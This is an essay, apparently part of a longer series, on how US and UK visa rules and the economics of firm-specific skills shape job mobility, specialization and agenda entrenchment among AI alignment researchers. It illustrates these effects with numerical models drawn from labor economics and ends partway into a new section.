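When a researcher who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident changes employers in the United States, the new employer has to get the government's permission to employ them. Many alignment researchers face this problem, because Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and FAR.AI all have offices around San Francisco Bay.

Immigration officials consider a researcher's employer and occupation, not their research agenda. A researcher at a frontier lab can usually move from interpretability to evaluations without changing their visa. At an organization with only one research agenda, a researcher who leaves the agenda must also leave the employer, so the visa ties them to both.

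### Changing employers or losing a job

The H-1B is the main US visa for skilled workers. An employer petitions the government to let a named person do a particular job. The permission lasts up to three years and the employer can renew it once, though people far enough into a green-card application can usually extend it further.

Before 2000, H-1B holders who wanted to change employers had to wait for the government to approve a new petition, which could take over six months. Depew, Norlander and Sørensen (2013) explain in *Flight of the H-1B* that visa holders can now switch as soon as the new employer files the petition. According to the law firm Ogletree, filing fees generally ranged from about $960 to $7,595 before September 2025. An organization that pays six-figure salaries can afford these fees, but it must also be willing to do the paperwork. An independent researcher living on a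 grant usually has no employer to file a petition.

Some visa holders who lose their jobs currently get a grace period of up to 60 days. Shen (2026) explains in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, that workers can use the grace period only once per authorized period, that it doesn't allow them to work, and that officials can shorten or refuse it. Some people stay longer by applying for another status, but not all of these options include permission to work, according to guidance reprinted by Temple University.

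Sixty days is a short time to find a job in a small field. Someone on an H-1B in Abram Demski's position a month after leaving MIRI would have had only about a month left.

In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed abolishing the grace period to restore "a direct relationship" between a person's immigration status and their job (official abstract, NoticeWatch, *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period*, 2026). De Guzman (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas* that the government could then consider some workers removable as soon as their jobs ended. The public could comment until November 10. Shen, whose organization represents employers, argued that the change would push skilled people out of the country when other firms wanted to hire them.

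Some workers may already have less protection than the rule suggests. The law firm Fredrikson passes on reports from immigration lawyers that more people are receiving notices to appear in immigration court after their employer withdraws its petition, even when a new employer has filed on time. (These reports come without a count.)

Someone who leaves by choice can arrange the next visa petition before resigning. Losing the grace period would therefore hurt researchers most when their group closes suddenly, or when they want to quit on principle without another job arranged.

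### The green-card queue

Many H-1B holders want a green card, which gives permanent residence and the freedom to work for anyone. Their employer usually sponsors the application. Wright (2026), in *The Missing Margin*, describes how the cost of leaving changes along the way:

- **Labor certification.** The employer has to show that no qualified US worker is available for the job. The filing date sets the researcher's place in the queue.
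- **Immigrant petition.** The employer then petitions for the researcher's permanent residence. Anyone who leaves before the government approves this petition has to start again from nothing. After approval, they keep their place in the queue, but a new employer has to repeat both steps, which takes one to two years.
- **Final application.** The researcher files this on reaching the front of the queue. After another 180 days, they can move to a job in the "same or similar" occupation without restarting.

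A researcher loses the most by leaving between the first filing and the approval of the petition. But the wait after approval can be much longer, because the law limits how many green cards go to people from each country. According to Wright, people from most countries reach the front of the queue 18 to 24 months after the first filing, while Chinese nationals wait three to five years and Indian nationals at least seven to ten. A researcher born in India may therefore find it much harder to change employers than one with the same skills and outside offer who was born elsewhere.

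An interpretability researcher who moves to evaluations should easily pass the "same or similar" test, but a mathematician who takes a software engineering job might find it harder.

### Moving from a nonprofit to a lab

Companies compete for new H-1B visas, which are capped at 65,000 a year plus 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees. Universities and some nonprofit research organizations can sponsor people outside this cap. In its listing from about 2024, METR told applicants it could "likely sponsor a cap-exempt H-1B visa". The law firm Duane Morris notes that cap-exempt employers can hire immediately, while companies must wait for an annual lottery.

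This helps the researcher get a first job but makes the next move harder. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, explains that a company has to enter the lottery to hire someone from a cap-exempt employer, but not to hire an H-1B holder from another company. Researchers who start at a cap-exempt nonprofit are therefore at a disadvantage. Those who start at a company can move to such a nonprofit without the lottery and can generally go back later, because they have already been counted against the cap.

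Highly paid researchers have better odds in the visa lottery than most applicants. Under a rule that took effect in February 2026, a job at the highest of four wage levels gets four entries and a job at the lowest level gets one, according to MU Visa Advisor, a university blog. A frontier lab's salary would probably fall in the highest level. If each entry had a 15% chance, four entries would give a chance of about 48% (1 − 0.85⁴).

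Suppose a lab offers two METR researchers a job that each values at $125,000 a year more than their current one, and both expect to work for three more years. The first is a US citizen, who can start at once and gains $375,000. The second has a cap-exempt H-1B and gets the offer in April, just after that year's lottery. They have to enter the next lottery and can't start until October of the next year, 18 months after the offer. The remaining year and a half in the new job would be worth $187,500 to them, but they have only a 48% chance of getting it, so the offer is worth about $90,000. That is less than a quarter of what it is worth to the first researcher, even if the lab holds the job open.

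Duane Morris notes that a company's employee can be exempt from the lottery if they spend at least half their working time on duties at an exempt institution. A lab researcher with a large joint project at a university might qualify.

The exemption may also change. Espinoza Jaen (2026) reports that in August DHS sent the White House a plan to revise who qualifies, but had not released the text. If nonprofits such as METR lost the exemption, they would have to use the lottery for new hires too.

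### The $100,000 fee

In September 2025, President Trump also announced a $100,000 payment for new H-1B petitions. AIP's *Visa and immigration policy* explains that the payment seemed at first to cover all new petitions, but guidance a month later limited it to those for people outside the United States. Cap-exempt employers had to pay too, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *First Circuit Denies Government’s Request to Stay Decision* (2026).

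The fee never applied to renewals, to students already in the country who switched to an H-1B, or to H-1B holders who moved between US employers. It therefore made researchers expensive to hire from abroad but did not directly penalize leaving a job. However, someone who lost a job and went home could have become much more expensive for the next US employer to hire.

Courts have disagreed about whether the fee is legal. A judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025. In June 2026, a judge in Massachusetts sided with 20 states and struck it down as an unlawful tax, as CBS News reported in *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). In July, an appeals court refused to restore it while the government appealed.

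The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026) nevertheless extended the policy on September 18. The extension runs through September 2027, according to Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026). On September 30, a federal judge in California blocked it on procedural grounds. As of late November 2026, employers were not paying the fee because DHS had suspended it while the cases continued. The fee could still return, since the Washington ruling in its favor is also under appeal, according to the law firm Littler.

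A separate proposal could affect moves between alignment employers more directly. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published in August, would charge $103,265 for every petition subject to the cap, on top of any other fee. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that this would include petitions for new hires who are already in the country. Cap-exempt employers would not pay. According to Ogletree, an employer that takes over an existing H-1B would not pay either, and the fee would start with petitions filed in 2027.

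A lab that hires an H-1B holder from METR generally needs a new place under the cap, so it would presumably have to pay the new fee. The old fee did not apply to that move as long as the researcher stayed in the United States. At the salaries Anthropic advertised in March 2026, the new fee would equal 20% to 30% of a recruit's first-year pay. A frontier lab might pay that for someone it particularly wanted, but a startup might not.

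### How often visa holders change jobs

The evidence that these rules make visa holders change jobs less often is mixed. *How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* (Hunt and Xie, 2019) used a national survey of college graduates in the United States and found that people on temporary work visas changed jobs voluntarily about as often as similar US-born workers. But job changes rose sharply when visa holders received permanent residence, which implies that while applying for it, they had changed jobs about 20% less than they otherwise would have.

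Hunt and Xie conclude that employers probably don't have strong power over these workers. In an earlier version, Hunt (2017) also looked at people's reasons for moving and inferred that applicants would accept a small professional sacrifice for a green card but not a large one. An average rate of job change doesn't rule out some lock-in, because visa holders might have moved more often than other workers if the law had let them.

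Depew and colleagues also found a good deal of movement among 72,575 employees of six large Indian IT firms in the United States from 2003 to 2011. Outside the Great Recession, low pay drove these workers to other firms about as strongly as it did in studies of workers without visa restrictions. During the recession, pay had much less effect on whether they quit, and more of them returned to India.

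The data did not record workers' visa types. Some workers held L-1 visas, which do not allow a change of employer, so H-1B holders may have been more mobile than the results suggest. On the other hand, Depew and colleagues assumed that almost everyone who left a firm without returning to India had found another US job. The workers' skills were also in demand at many firms, whereas an agent foundations researcher has few possible sponsors even when hiring is strong, and may be closer to the position of the IT workers during the recession.

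Wright studied the green-card process by matching LinkedIn career histories to government visa records. Before the labor-certification filing, H-1B workers moved to other employers at a rate of about 34 moves per 100 workers a year. Afterwards the rate fell by more than a quarter, to 24 or 25, while it hardly changed for similar US workers. Promotions and other moves within the same firm fell by 58% to 65%, which Wright attributes to employers having less need to compete for people who can't easily leave.

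Wright had to infer who held an H-1B, and the main comparison covers only 8% to 9% of those workers, because few profiles showed jobs both before and after the filing. Wright finds that moves to other employers picked up again soon after the filing, including among Indian workers, and credits the rule that lets applicants take a pending application to a new job. But by Wright's own account, Indian workers wait many years before that rule can help them. The approval of the employer's petition, which secures a worker's place in the queue, may better explain why moves recovered so soon.

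Hunt and Xie's estimate of a 20% fall is close to Wright's estimate of a quarter, though their methods differ. They disagree mainly about what to infer from such a fall about employers' power. The effect on pay is less certain. Wright cites an estimate that being tied to a job while applying reduces earnings by 4.7%, and Canadian research that found permanent residence raised earnings by 5.7%. Depew and colleagues cite two older American studies that found raises of 20% to 25% after workers received a green card.

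None of this research covers alignment researchers specifically, but it suggests that the H-1B alone reduces job changes only modestly where many employers want the same skills, and that the green-card process is a bigger obstacle.

### Visas that depend less on one employer

The O-1 visa, for people with extraordinary ability, has no annual cap, so a researcher at METR who qualifies can join a lab without entering the H-1B lottery. But an employer or agent still has to petition for them, and an O-1 holder who changes employers, unlike an H-1B holder, generally has to wait for approval before starting the new job. O-1 holders also have the 60-day grace period, and would lose it under the DHS proposal.

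Scientists usually qualify by meeting several criteria, such as publishing scholarly articles, reviewing other people's work or earning a high salary. These criteria suit a well-paid machine learning researcher with conference papers. A theorist who has published mainly on the Alignment Forum, or whose best work is secret, may have the same trouble proving their qualifications to an immigration officer as to a university.

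Researchers can also petition for their own green cards, either as people of extraordinary ability or because their work is in the national interest. An approved petition does not depend on an employer, so they can leave a job without losing the petition. But they still have to wait in their country's queue, and usually need a work visa in the meantime. For an Indian researcher, that can mean years of depending on employers.

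The UK's Global Talent visa lets researchers change employers, work for themselves or live on a grant without finding a sponsor. Applicants need an eligible prize or the endorsement of an approved body, which favors people with a conventional record. A Google DeepMind researcher in London with this visa could resign to work alone on an unpopular agenda for as long as their money lasted. A colleague on the ordinary Skilled Worker visa would need another employer to sponsor them.

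## Why researchers may avoid learning narrow skills

Researchers whose skills only one employer wants are in a weak position to negotiate, like those whose visas depend on one employer. Researchers who expect this may decide not to learn those skills. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It arises when one side makes an investment that is worth much more inside a relationship than outside it, and the two sides bargain over the return later, with no contract fixing the split in advance.

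### Bargaining over a skill after learning it

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, built on Oliver Williamson's work and gave the example of a printing press owner who installs a press for a newspaper publisher. The publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the press and $1,500 to run it. The next-best customer would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is bad and cut the payment to just over $3,500, and the owner will do no better by refusing. The owner can make threats too, because a newspaper loses a lot if it can't print. People who expect this kind of trouble invest less in equipment that suits only one customer.

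The publisher could avoid the problem by buying the press, but an employer can't buy a researcher, so the two have to rely on promises, which are hard to enforce when the investment is a skill. *Firm Provision of General Training and Specific Human Capital Acquisition* (Casas-Arce, 2004) follows Oliver Hart and John Moore in assuming that an employer and a worker can both see what the worker has learned but can't prove it to a court. This is plausible in research, where colleagues know who understands a theory but a judge would struggle to find out.

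Suppose a researcher would have to give up 10 units of value, in effort and lost papers, to learn an agenda's methods. The skill would add 16 units to their output on that agenda and nothing elsewhere. If the researcher and employer would later split the gain evenly, the researcher would get only 8, so they decline to learn the methods, and the net gain of 6 is lost. Acemoglu also considers a harsher case, in which the employer sets the wage without bargaining. The employer then has no reason to pay more than the researcher could earn elsewhere, so the researcher gets nothing for the skill.

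An employer can therefore lose by having too much bargaining power. If the researcher could count on 65% of the gain, they would learn the methods and get 10.4, and the employer would keep 5.6 instead of nothing. *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (Grout, 1984) studies the reverse situation, in which a firm invests and then bargains with a union. Without binding contracts, the firm invests less if the union has any power, and beyond a certain point more power makes the union worse off too.

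The choice changes if the skill has some value elsewhere. Under Acemoglu's wage formula, the researcher gets

*v* + (16 − *v*) / 2

where *v* is what the skill is worth to other employers. If *v* is 6, the researcher gets 6 plus half of the remaining 10, which is 11, and accepts. Even a value of 4 would be enough to break even.

This result assumes that an outside offer raises the researcher's pay even if they never take it. Kessler and Lülfesmann (2002), in *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited*, assume instead that an outside offer only sets a minimum, so the researcher gets half of what they produce or the outside wage, whichever is higher. The researcher would then gain at most 8 from learning the methods, and would still decline. According to Kessler and Lülfesmann, the offer has its full effect only if someone can take the other job briefly, at full pay, while the bargaining continues.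 They cite experiments and a study of British manufacturing suggesting that pay does not rise one-for-one with outside offers. The figure of 11 is therefore probably too high, and researchers may need skills with more outside value than the formula suggests.

### The chance that the agenda ends

Alignment researchers may have less to fear from an employer who exploits them than from the cancellation of their research agenda. The leaders of a nonprofit can't keep what they save on salaries, and they usually share the researchers' goals. But a funder may withdraw, the leaders may change direction, or the results may show that the agenda doesn't work. Wang and Barney (2006) argue in *Employee incentives to make firm-specific investments* that risk to a firm's core resources affects employees' willingness to specialize even if nobody tries to exploit them.

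Let *q* be the chance that the agenda ends before the researcher can use the skill there. They would then have only its outside value, so the expected return is

*v* + (1 − *q*) × (16 − *v*) / 2

The table compares this with the skill's expected value to the researcher and employer together. Learning still costs 10.

| Chance that the agenda ends | Researcher's return if the skill is worth 6 elsewhere | Total value | Researcher's return if it is worth nothing elsewhere | Total value |
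|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| 20% | 10 | 14 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| 40% | 9 | 12 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 60% | 8 | 10 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

With an outside value of 6, the researcher is unwilling to learn the methods once the chance of closure passes 20%, although the methods are worth learning until it reaches 60%. With no outside value and a 40% chance of closure, the total return is below 10, so even a researcher who could keep all of it should refuse to learn them, and the refusal leaves nobody worse off.

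The risk adds up if the skill's benefits arrive slowly. Suppose the benefit of 16 arrives as 4 a year for four years, and the agenda has a one-in-five chance of closing before each year's work begins. The expected total is about 9.4, so a fairly modest annual risk can make a wholly specific skill a bad investment.

Leaders who can drop a failing agenda quickly will waste less money on it, but their staff may specialize less. Wang and Lim (2008), in *Real options and real value*, model projects that give a firm this flexibility. They find that it can strengthen or weaken employees' incentive to specialize, and that the loss from weaker incentives sometimes exceeds the benefit of the flexibility. A group that moves people to new topics when it closes old ones would probably weaken the incentive less than one that lays them off.

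### What employers can offer

Becker proposed that the employer and the worker share the cost of training. In the original example, if the employer covers half the cost, each side pays 5 and gets 8, so both gain if they keep to the agreement. But Klein and colleagues point out that the employer could still cut the wage afterwards to what the researcher could earn elsewhere, and that the researcher could threaten to quit unless the employer gave up its share of the gains. The employer may also find it hard to check what it is paying for. A researcher given six paid months to study the agenda's theory might spend some of that time on a paper that other employers would like better.

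A long contract can rule out the pay cut. It also gives the employer less reason to exaggerate its money problems, since the employer would have to lay people off instead of paying them less. But a guaranteed wage doesn't reward learning if the researcher gets it whether or not they learn. The contract also ties the group to a plan that may turn out to be wrong. *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (Hart and Moore, 2004) describes the general trade-off. A loose contract leaves the most room to adapt but may weaken the incentive to invest, while a tight one protects that incentive by excluding some options.

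Some long contracts protect the employer's investment instead. Kessler and Lülfesmann give the example of the German revenue service, which trained tax officials for three years and charged them about DM 25,000 if they quit within five years of finishing. Courts are often reluctant to enforce such penalties. Unvested company shares can have a similar effect.

Promotion can reward a skill that no contract could describe. Prendergast (1993), in *The Role of Promotion in Inducing Specific Human Capital Acquisition*, considers an employer that can commit to a wage for each job but is tempted to deny that a worker has learned anything. Suppose a researcher who knows the agenda's methods produces 104 in an ordinary post and 116 in a senior one, while someone who doesn't know them produces 100 in the ordinary post and would do badly in the senior one. If the senior post pays 11 more, the employer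 will promote the skilled researcher rather than deny the skill, because the promotion raises output by 12. The researcher also benefits, because the raise of 11 exceeds the cost of 10 to learn the methods.

Promotion fails as an incentive when the skill is almost as useful without it. If the researcher would produce 110 in the ordinary post, promoting them adds only 6. The employer won't raise their pay by 11 to gain 6, and a raise of less than 6 doesn't cover the cost of learning. A small theory group in which junior and senior staff prove the same kind of theorem is probably in this position. The group could instead promise to either promote people or let them go, which restores the incentive but wastes the skills of those who leave.

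Oosterbeek, Sloof and Sonnemans (2001), in *Promotion rules and skill acquisition*, tested both rules in a laboratory. Participants playing workers could pay 25 to raise their chance of being highly productive from 25% to 75%. When employers had reason to promote productive workers and dismiss the rest, investing was worth 55 on average. Workers usually invested, and employers typically dismissed people who could still have done useful work. When workers could stay without a promotion, investing was worth only 20, so a purely selfish worker would have refused. Many invested anyway. Oosterbeek and colleagues explain this by reciprocity, a willingness to give something up to reward fair treatment or punish unfair treatment. Staff of a small group with a shared mission may well trust each other at least as much as strangers in a laboratory do, though they would be risking years of their careers.

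An employer's reputation can also take the place of a contract. Klein and colleagues expect this to work best at growing firms, because a firm that cheats its current staff will have to pay future recruits more. A growing nonprofit such as Resolution therefore has a strong reason to treat its specialists well, while a group whose last grant is about to run out has much less reason to do so.

Severance pay deals with cancellation more directly. The researcher who faces a 40% chance of closure and has a skill worth 6 elsewhere expects 9 and declines. A promise of 4 if the agenda closes would raise this to 10.6 and reduce the employer's expected gain from 3 to 1.4, which is still better than nothing. However, severance usually goes to everyone who loses their job, including people who learned nothing. It therefore makes joining a risky agenda more attractive, but encourages learning only where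 the job requires it. A nonprofit with a single funder may also have no money left to pay severance, unless the funder has set some aside.

Kessler and Lülfesmann suggest that general training can help with specific training. In their model, the employer pays for both. Suppose an employee's general skills are worth 10 anywhere and specific training adds 16 with the present employer. Half of 26 is 13, so the employee is able to claim 3 of the gain from the specific training. If the general skills are worth 20, half of the total is only 18. The employee gets the outside wage of 20 instead, and the employer keeps the whole 16. General training thus makes an employer more willing to pay for specific training. (They mention a survey of evening MBA students at Berkeley, in which employers paid a larger share of the tuition for people who had worked there longer.)

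But a researcher who has to put in the effort of learning is worse off in the second case, because the specific skill adds nothing to their pay. Casas-Arce studies a situation closer to this one, in which the employer provides general training and the worker then decides how much specific skill to acquire. The training encourages specialization only if the two kinds of skill make each other more productive. For example, a course in machine learning engineering might let a theorist test the agenda's ideas, and so raise the value of learning its methods from 16 to 22. The theorist's half would then be 11, and they would learn the methods. If the course were useful only elsewhere, the theorist could take it without learning the agenda's methods.

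Some evidence suggests that employers see the need for such measures. Wang, He and Mahoney (2009), in *Firm-specific knowledge resources and competitive advantage*, argue that employees with foresight may be reluctant to specialize without safeguards. *Governing Firm-Specific Knowledge Assets* (Organizations and Markets, 2009) summarizes their finding that firms that depend more on firm-specific knowledge are more likely to adopt arrangements that reduce the fear of hold-up. This doesn't show how much more those firms' employees learned as a result.

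### Narrow skills as a signal

Shad Morris and colleagues (2017), in *Firm-specific human capital investments as a signal of general value*, dispute the hold-up argument's assumption that a specific skill is useless to other employers. They argue that someone who has learned one employer's peculiar methods has shown a willingness to learn such methods, and that another employer with its own peculiar methods may pay for that willingness.

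Suppose 50 of 100 applicants would be willing to learn a new group's theory. If 40 of those 50 have mastered some other narrow theory, and so have 10 of the unwilling applicants, then 80% of the applicants with a narrow theory are willing. In the earlier example, the researcher would break even if this evidence of willingness were worth just 4 to other employers, even though those employers have no use for the methods themselves.

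The signal works only if other employers can see that the person has learned something difficult, which is a problem for secret research and for theories that few outsiders understand. Even then, employers could take years spent on logical induction as evidence that someone will learn whatever a job requires, or that they care about logical induction and will be unhappy doing anything else. When MATS scored applicants for its experimental track, it gave less credit for research experience in distant areas. Some applicants with that experience may have been excellent learners, but MATS seems to have valued relevance more.

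### Evidence from alignment research

Short-term funding makes the problem plausible in alignment. If it took six months to learn singular learning theory well enough to contribute, someone at Timaeus whose contract depended on a one-year grant could count on only six months of using it, and someone on a six-month grant could count on none. (Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long it takes.) But recruits can learn some of the theory while being paid, so Timaeus shares the cost of their training.

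AFFINE's complaint that funders want results within months also fits this explanation, but short deadlines would push people toward quick projects even if nobody worried about bargaining or closure.

Some people do learn narrow theories despite poor outside options, as MIRI's agent foundations researchers did. Caring about the work makes this easier. If a researcher in the original example values the added progress at 5, the total to divide is 21, and half of that is 10.5. Others may specialize because it makes them hard to replace.

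Nobody has measured how often alignment researchers decide against learning an agenda's methods, how employers share the gains with those who learn them, or how often agendas close. Good data are scarce in other fields too. Oosterbeek and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment partly because economists probably can't verify what a worker has learned if a court can't.

A researcher who learns PyTorch instead of updateless decision theory may fear getting too little of the gain from learning the theory, expect the agenda to close, or think PyTorch is more useful. Observing the choice isn't enough to tell which reason applies. A funder could learn more by extending the contracts of some randomly chosen researchers on the same agenda from six months to three years. If they then spent more time on the theory than their colleagues did, job insecurity had probably been holding them back. If they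 did so only when the employer also promised a raise for mastering it, the more likely obstacle was how they and the employer would split the gain.

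## How specialized staff come to defend an agenda

Once researchers have learned a narrow skill, they have a reason to want the work that uses it to continue. Leaders can support that work through funding and hiring, and other staff can support it through advice and lobbying. Some do this deliberately, but a group can keep an outdated agenda even if everyone in it is honest.

### Leaders who make themselves hard to replace

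Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, studied managers who invest their company's money in things that are worth more under their own management than under anyone else's. This is entrenchment, because it makes the manager costly to replace. In the model, a manager's pay rises with the difference

value of the company under this manager − value under the best replacement

Compensation here includes perks and the freedom to pursue favorite projects. The manager negotiates it with the board after making the investment. By then the money has been spent, and the board only wants the best person to run what the company now owns.

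A research director could do the same with a funder's money. Suppose the director can start up to three projects built around their own methods, at a cost of 25 each. Under the director, the first would produce results worth 50, the second 30 and the third 18. The best replacement knows the methods less well and would get 30% less from each. The funder would want only the first two projects, since the third costs 7 more than it yields. But the third project would increase the director's advantage over the replacement by 5.4. If the director can claim half of that, as salary or as more freedom to choose the next projects, the third project is worth 2.7 to them.

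In the model, only the manager's own shares in the company discourage such projects. Nonprofit directors have no shares, so their concern for the mission must discourage them instead. A director who felt half of the loss of 7 as their own would refuse the third project, but one who felt only a quarter of it would go ahead.

Unlike people who face the hold-up problem and invest too little, these managers invest too much, because they are spending other people's money.

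Junior staff can entrench themselves too. Shleifer and Vishny mention a secretary who designs a filing system nobody else can follow, and a plant manager who is always in the middle of a project only he can finish. A research engineer could get the same protection from an undocumented codebase. Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006) model a division head who acts to make the company less likely to sell the division.

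Shleifer and Vishny argue that hiring people is a weaker form of entrenchment because a successor can dismiss them. However, some staff are loyal to the leader personally, perhaps because the leader has promised them promotions that a successor might not honor. If they would quit when the leader goes, replacing the leader also means losing the team. The director Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive, a friend, left. A small research group that exists to pursue its founder's ideas could easily face the same risk of losing important people if it replaced its founder.

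A leader can also become hard to replace without trying. Shleifer and Vishny accept that most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for the company. Guembel, in *Managerial Legacies and Entrenchment*, adds that a new manager inherits the old one's work, so the company can't tell how much of its later performance is due to the newcomer. This makes it harder to give the newcomer the right incentives, so the company may be better off keeping a manager who has done badly. A funder who renews a research director's grant after a poor year may have the same reason.

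### Why skilled people turn down better methods

Skill alone can make a better method unattractive, even to someone who works alone and has nobody to manipulate. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models a person who gets better at a technology by using it. Each technology has a maximum productivity, so in the long run the person can keep improving only by switching to better ones. But the person loses some expertise with each switch, and loses more with a bigger leap. The prospect of a temporary drop in output may stop the person from ever switching.

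Leaving out random noise, output in the model is

*m* × (1 − *e*)

where *m* is the most that anyone could produce with the method and *e* measures how uncertain the researcher still is about how to use it. Suppose *m* is 100 for the present method and 120 for the next one. Some knowledge carries over, so on moving, *e* becomes half its old value plus 0.25.

- An expert with an *e* of 0.05 produces 95 now and would produce 87 in the first year after moving.
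- A beginner with an *e* of 0.4 produces 60 now and would produce 66 after moving.

If both consider only the coming year, the beginner switches to a better method and the expert doesn't. The beginner may eventually overtake the expert by continuing to adopt better methods. Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, mention industries in postwar Europe and Japan that rebuilt with the latest technology and overtook established competitors elsewhere.

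Karp and Lee added patience to the model. People who care about later years will accept a loss now, so they adopt new methods at least as readily as people who consider only the present. If people are patient enough, beginners never overtake experts. Alignment researchers who expect very powerful AI soon may behave much like the impatient people in the model.

### A vote on changing agendas

One expert who declines to switch does little harm to others, but a group of experts may be able to stop others from switching. *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996) models an economy whose members decide politically whether to allow new technologies. The model produces a long cycle of growth and stagnation, in which people who have mastered one technology block the next until they are phased out.

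An earlier version, *Choosing Not To Grow* (1992), models who votes for and against a new technology. In the model, people live for three periods and need two of them to learn to manage a technology. Managers earn more when many young people come to work for them, so they oppose a new technology that would draw the young away. The young favor it because they will earn more over their lives. Older people who never specialized also favor it, because they face less competition for ordinary jobs when some of the young are learning the new technology.

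In a growing economy with three equal generations, the specialists can win a majority only if they make up more than three-quarters of the two older generations. But in this version of the model, an economy that starts with enough specialists can stagnate permanently. Krusell and Rios-Rull give the example of typesetters, who were skilled in the old technology and managed to delay computerized typesetting in several industrialized countries.

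*Vested Interests and Resistance to Technology Adoption* presents another voting model, in which the burden of learning a new technology is enough to create opposition, even without managers who need junior staff. Age groups vote against the technology if they would lose more from learning it than they would gain from lower prices. In this model, older people may resist simply because they have less time left to benefit.

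The same conflict can arise in a research group. Suppose a specialist produces 100 units of work a year on the group's old agenda. On a new one, the specialist would produce 50 in the first year, 100 in the second and 120 a year after that. Switching would lose 50 units in the first year and gain 20 a year from the third, so it would increase the specialist's total output only if they have more than 4.5 years left to work.

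A newcomer has to learn whichever agenda they choose. On the old agenda, they might produce 50 in the first year and 100 a year afterwards. On the new one, they might produce as much as the specialist would after switching to it. If so, the two agendas are equally good for the newcomer over two years, and the new one is better after that.

| Years of work left | Specialist's gain from switching | Newcomer's gain from choosing the new agenda |
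|---|---|---|
| 2 | −50 | 0 |
| 3 | −30 | 20 |
| 4 | −10 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | 60 |
| 10 | 110 | 160 |

Suppose seven specialists and four newcomers vote on which agenda the whole group will pursue, and each votes for the one on which they would produce more. If everyone expects four more years of work, the old agenda wins by 7 votes to 4. But under the new agenda the newcomers would have produced 160 more units in total and the specialists only 70 fewer, so the group gives up 90 units of output.

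This can happen even if nobody is selfish about money. Specialists who care only about making AI safe can still go wrong if each considers their own output and overlooks their colleagues'.

The same staff can reach a different result if their expected time horizons change. If two of the seven specialists expect to have five years instead of four, they vote for the new agenda, which then wins by 6 to 5. So two people's guesses about when very powerful AI will arrive, or when they will leave the job, can decide what the whole group works on.

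Newcomers can also choose an agenda that leaves the group worse off. With six newcomers, five specialists and three years left, the new agenda wins by 6 to 5. The newcomers gain 120 but the specialists lose 150, so the group loses 30.

Postponing the vote favors the old agenda. If everyone in the group with seven specialists works on the old agenda for another year, the four newcomers learn it and can produce 100 a year, just like the specialists. With three years left, each of the eleven would lose 30 by switching, so they vote unanimously to stay. The newcomers' interests have changed, although they have learned nothing new about which agenda is better.

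The group could avoid the conflict by letting the specialists continue while the newcomers start the new agenda. Over four years this would produce more than either agenda alone (4,360, compared with 4,290 if everyone switches and 4,200 if everyone stays). But a single-agenda organization may not have the funding or supervisors for two agendas, and the specialists may object if they need junior staff for their own projects. The newcomers could also compensate the specialists for switching, but Krusell and Rios-Rull assume that people can't trade votes or promise such payments.

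### How staff preferences become policy

Leaders of research groups usually decide on the agenda, as they did at MIRI, and few groups put it to a vote. But leaders often depend on their specialists for information, which can give those specialists a lot of influence over the decision.

Milgrom and Roberts (1990) point out that executives must often rely for information on the employees whom a decision will affect, and those employees have a reason to exaggerate or withhold it. If a research director knows that specialists always overstate their agenda's chance of success by 20 percentage points, the director can subtract 20. But if only some exaggerate, the true figure behind a report of 50% could be 30% or 50%. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which has to ask the military how much the military needs. Congress can't separate real concerns about national security from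 career ambitions and rivalry between the services.

A narrow agenda probably makes this problem worse. Many machine learning researchers could check whether a sparse autoencoder outperforms a simpler method. Far fewer people could judge whether a result in logical induction is a step toward trustworthy AI, and most of them work on related problems.

Staff can also lobby, which Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, traces to the cost of changing jobs. People who could easily get an equally good job elsewhere don't need to fight a decision they dislike, but others will spend time trying to influence it, because employment contracts usually don't compensate them for such decisions. This suggests that researchers with specialized skills will lobby more than their colleagues, and people waiting for a green card might too.

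Milgrom and Roberts describe three ways that lobbying by staff does harm: it takes up people's time, it leads to bad decisions, and the rules meant to prevent it do harm of their own. A leader can't solve this by promising to ignore staff, because some of what they say will be useful and everyone knows the leader will want to act on it.

Organizations have tried several ways to reduce lobbying, and each has a drawback:

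- **Fixed budgets.** Shleifer and Vishny note that head offices often give each division a limited budget, which avoids a fight over every project. Some good projects then go unfunded.
- **Job security.** Milgrom and Roberts describe Japanese firms that offered key staff lifetime employment, small pay differences and promotion by seniority. Staff could then take part in decisions without having much to gain by distorting them. Few alignment groups have secure enough funding to promise this.
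- **Less discretion.** Milgrom recommends limiting leaders' freedom to decide, mainly on questions that matter a lot to employees but little to the organization. That might suit the division of computing time among teams. The choice of agenda matters too much to the organization for a fixed rule to be safe.

A group could still agree in advance on what result would count as failure, as ARC has partly done by calling its work a falsifiable bet. Staff would then have to argue about whether that result had occurred, which leaves less room for lobbying than a general debate about how promising the agenda is.

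Hiring is slower but may have the largest effect. If two specialists leave the group of eleven and the remaining staff replace them with other specialists, the old agenda keeps its 7 to 4 majority at a four-year horizon. If they hire two newcomers instead, the new agenda wins 6 to 5. Specialists find it easier to recognize skill in their own methods, so they may hire people like themselves without meaning to protect the agenda. MATS found in 2024 that groups may not want respected researchers who disagree with their leaders, which fits this pattern. But leaders who are right about AI risk would also avoid hiring people they think are wrong.

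### Telling self-interest from belief

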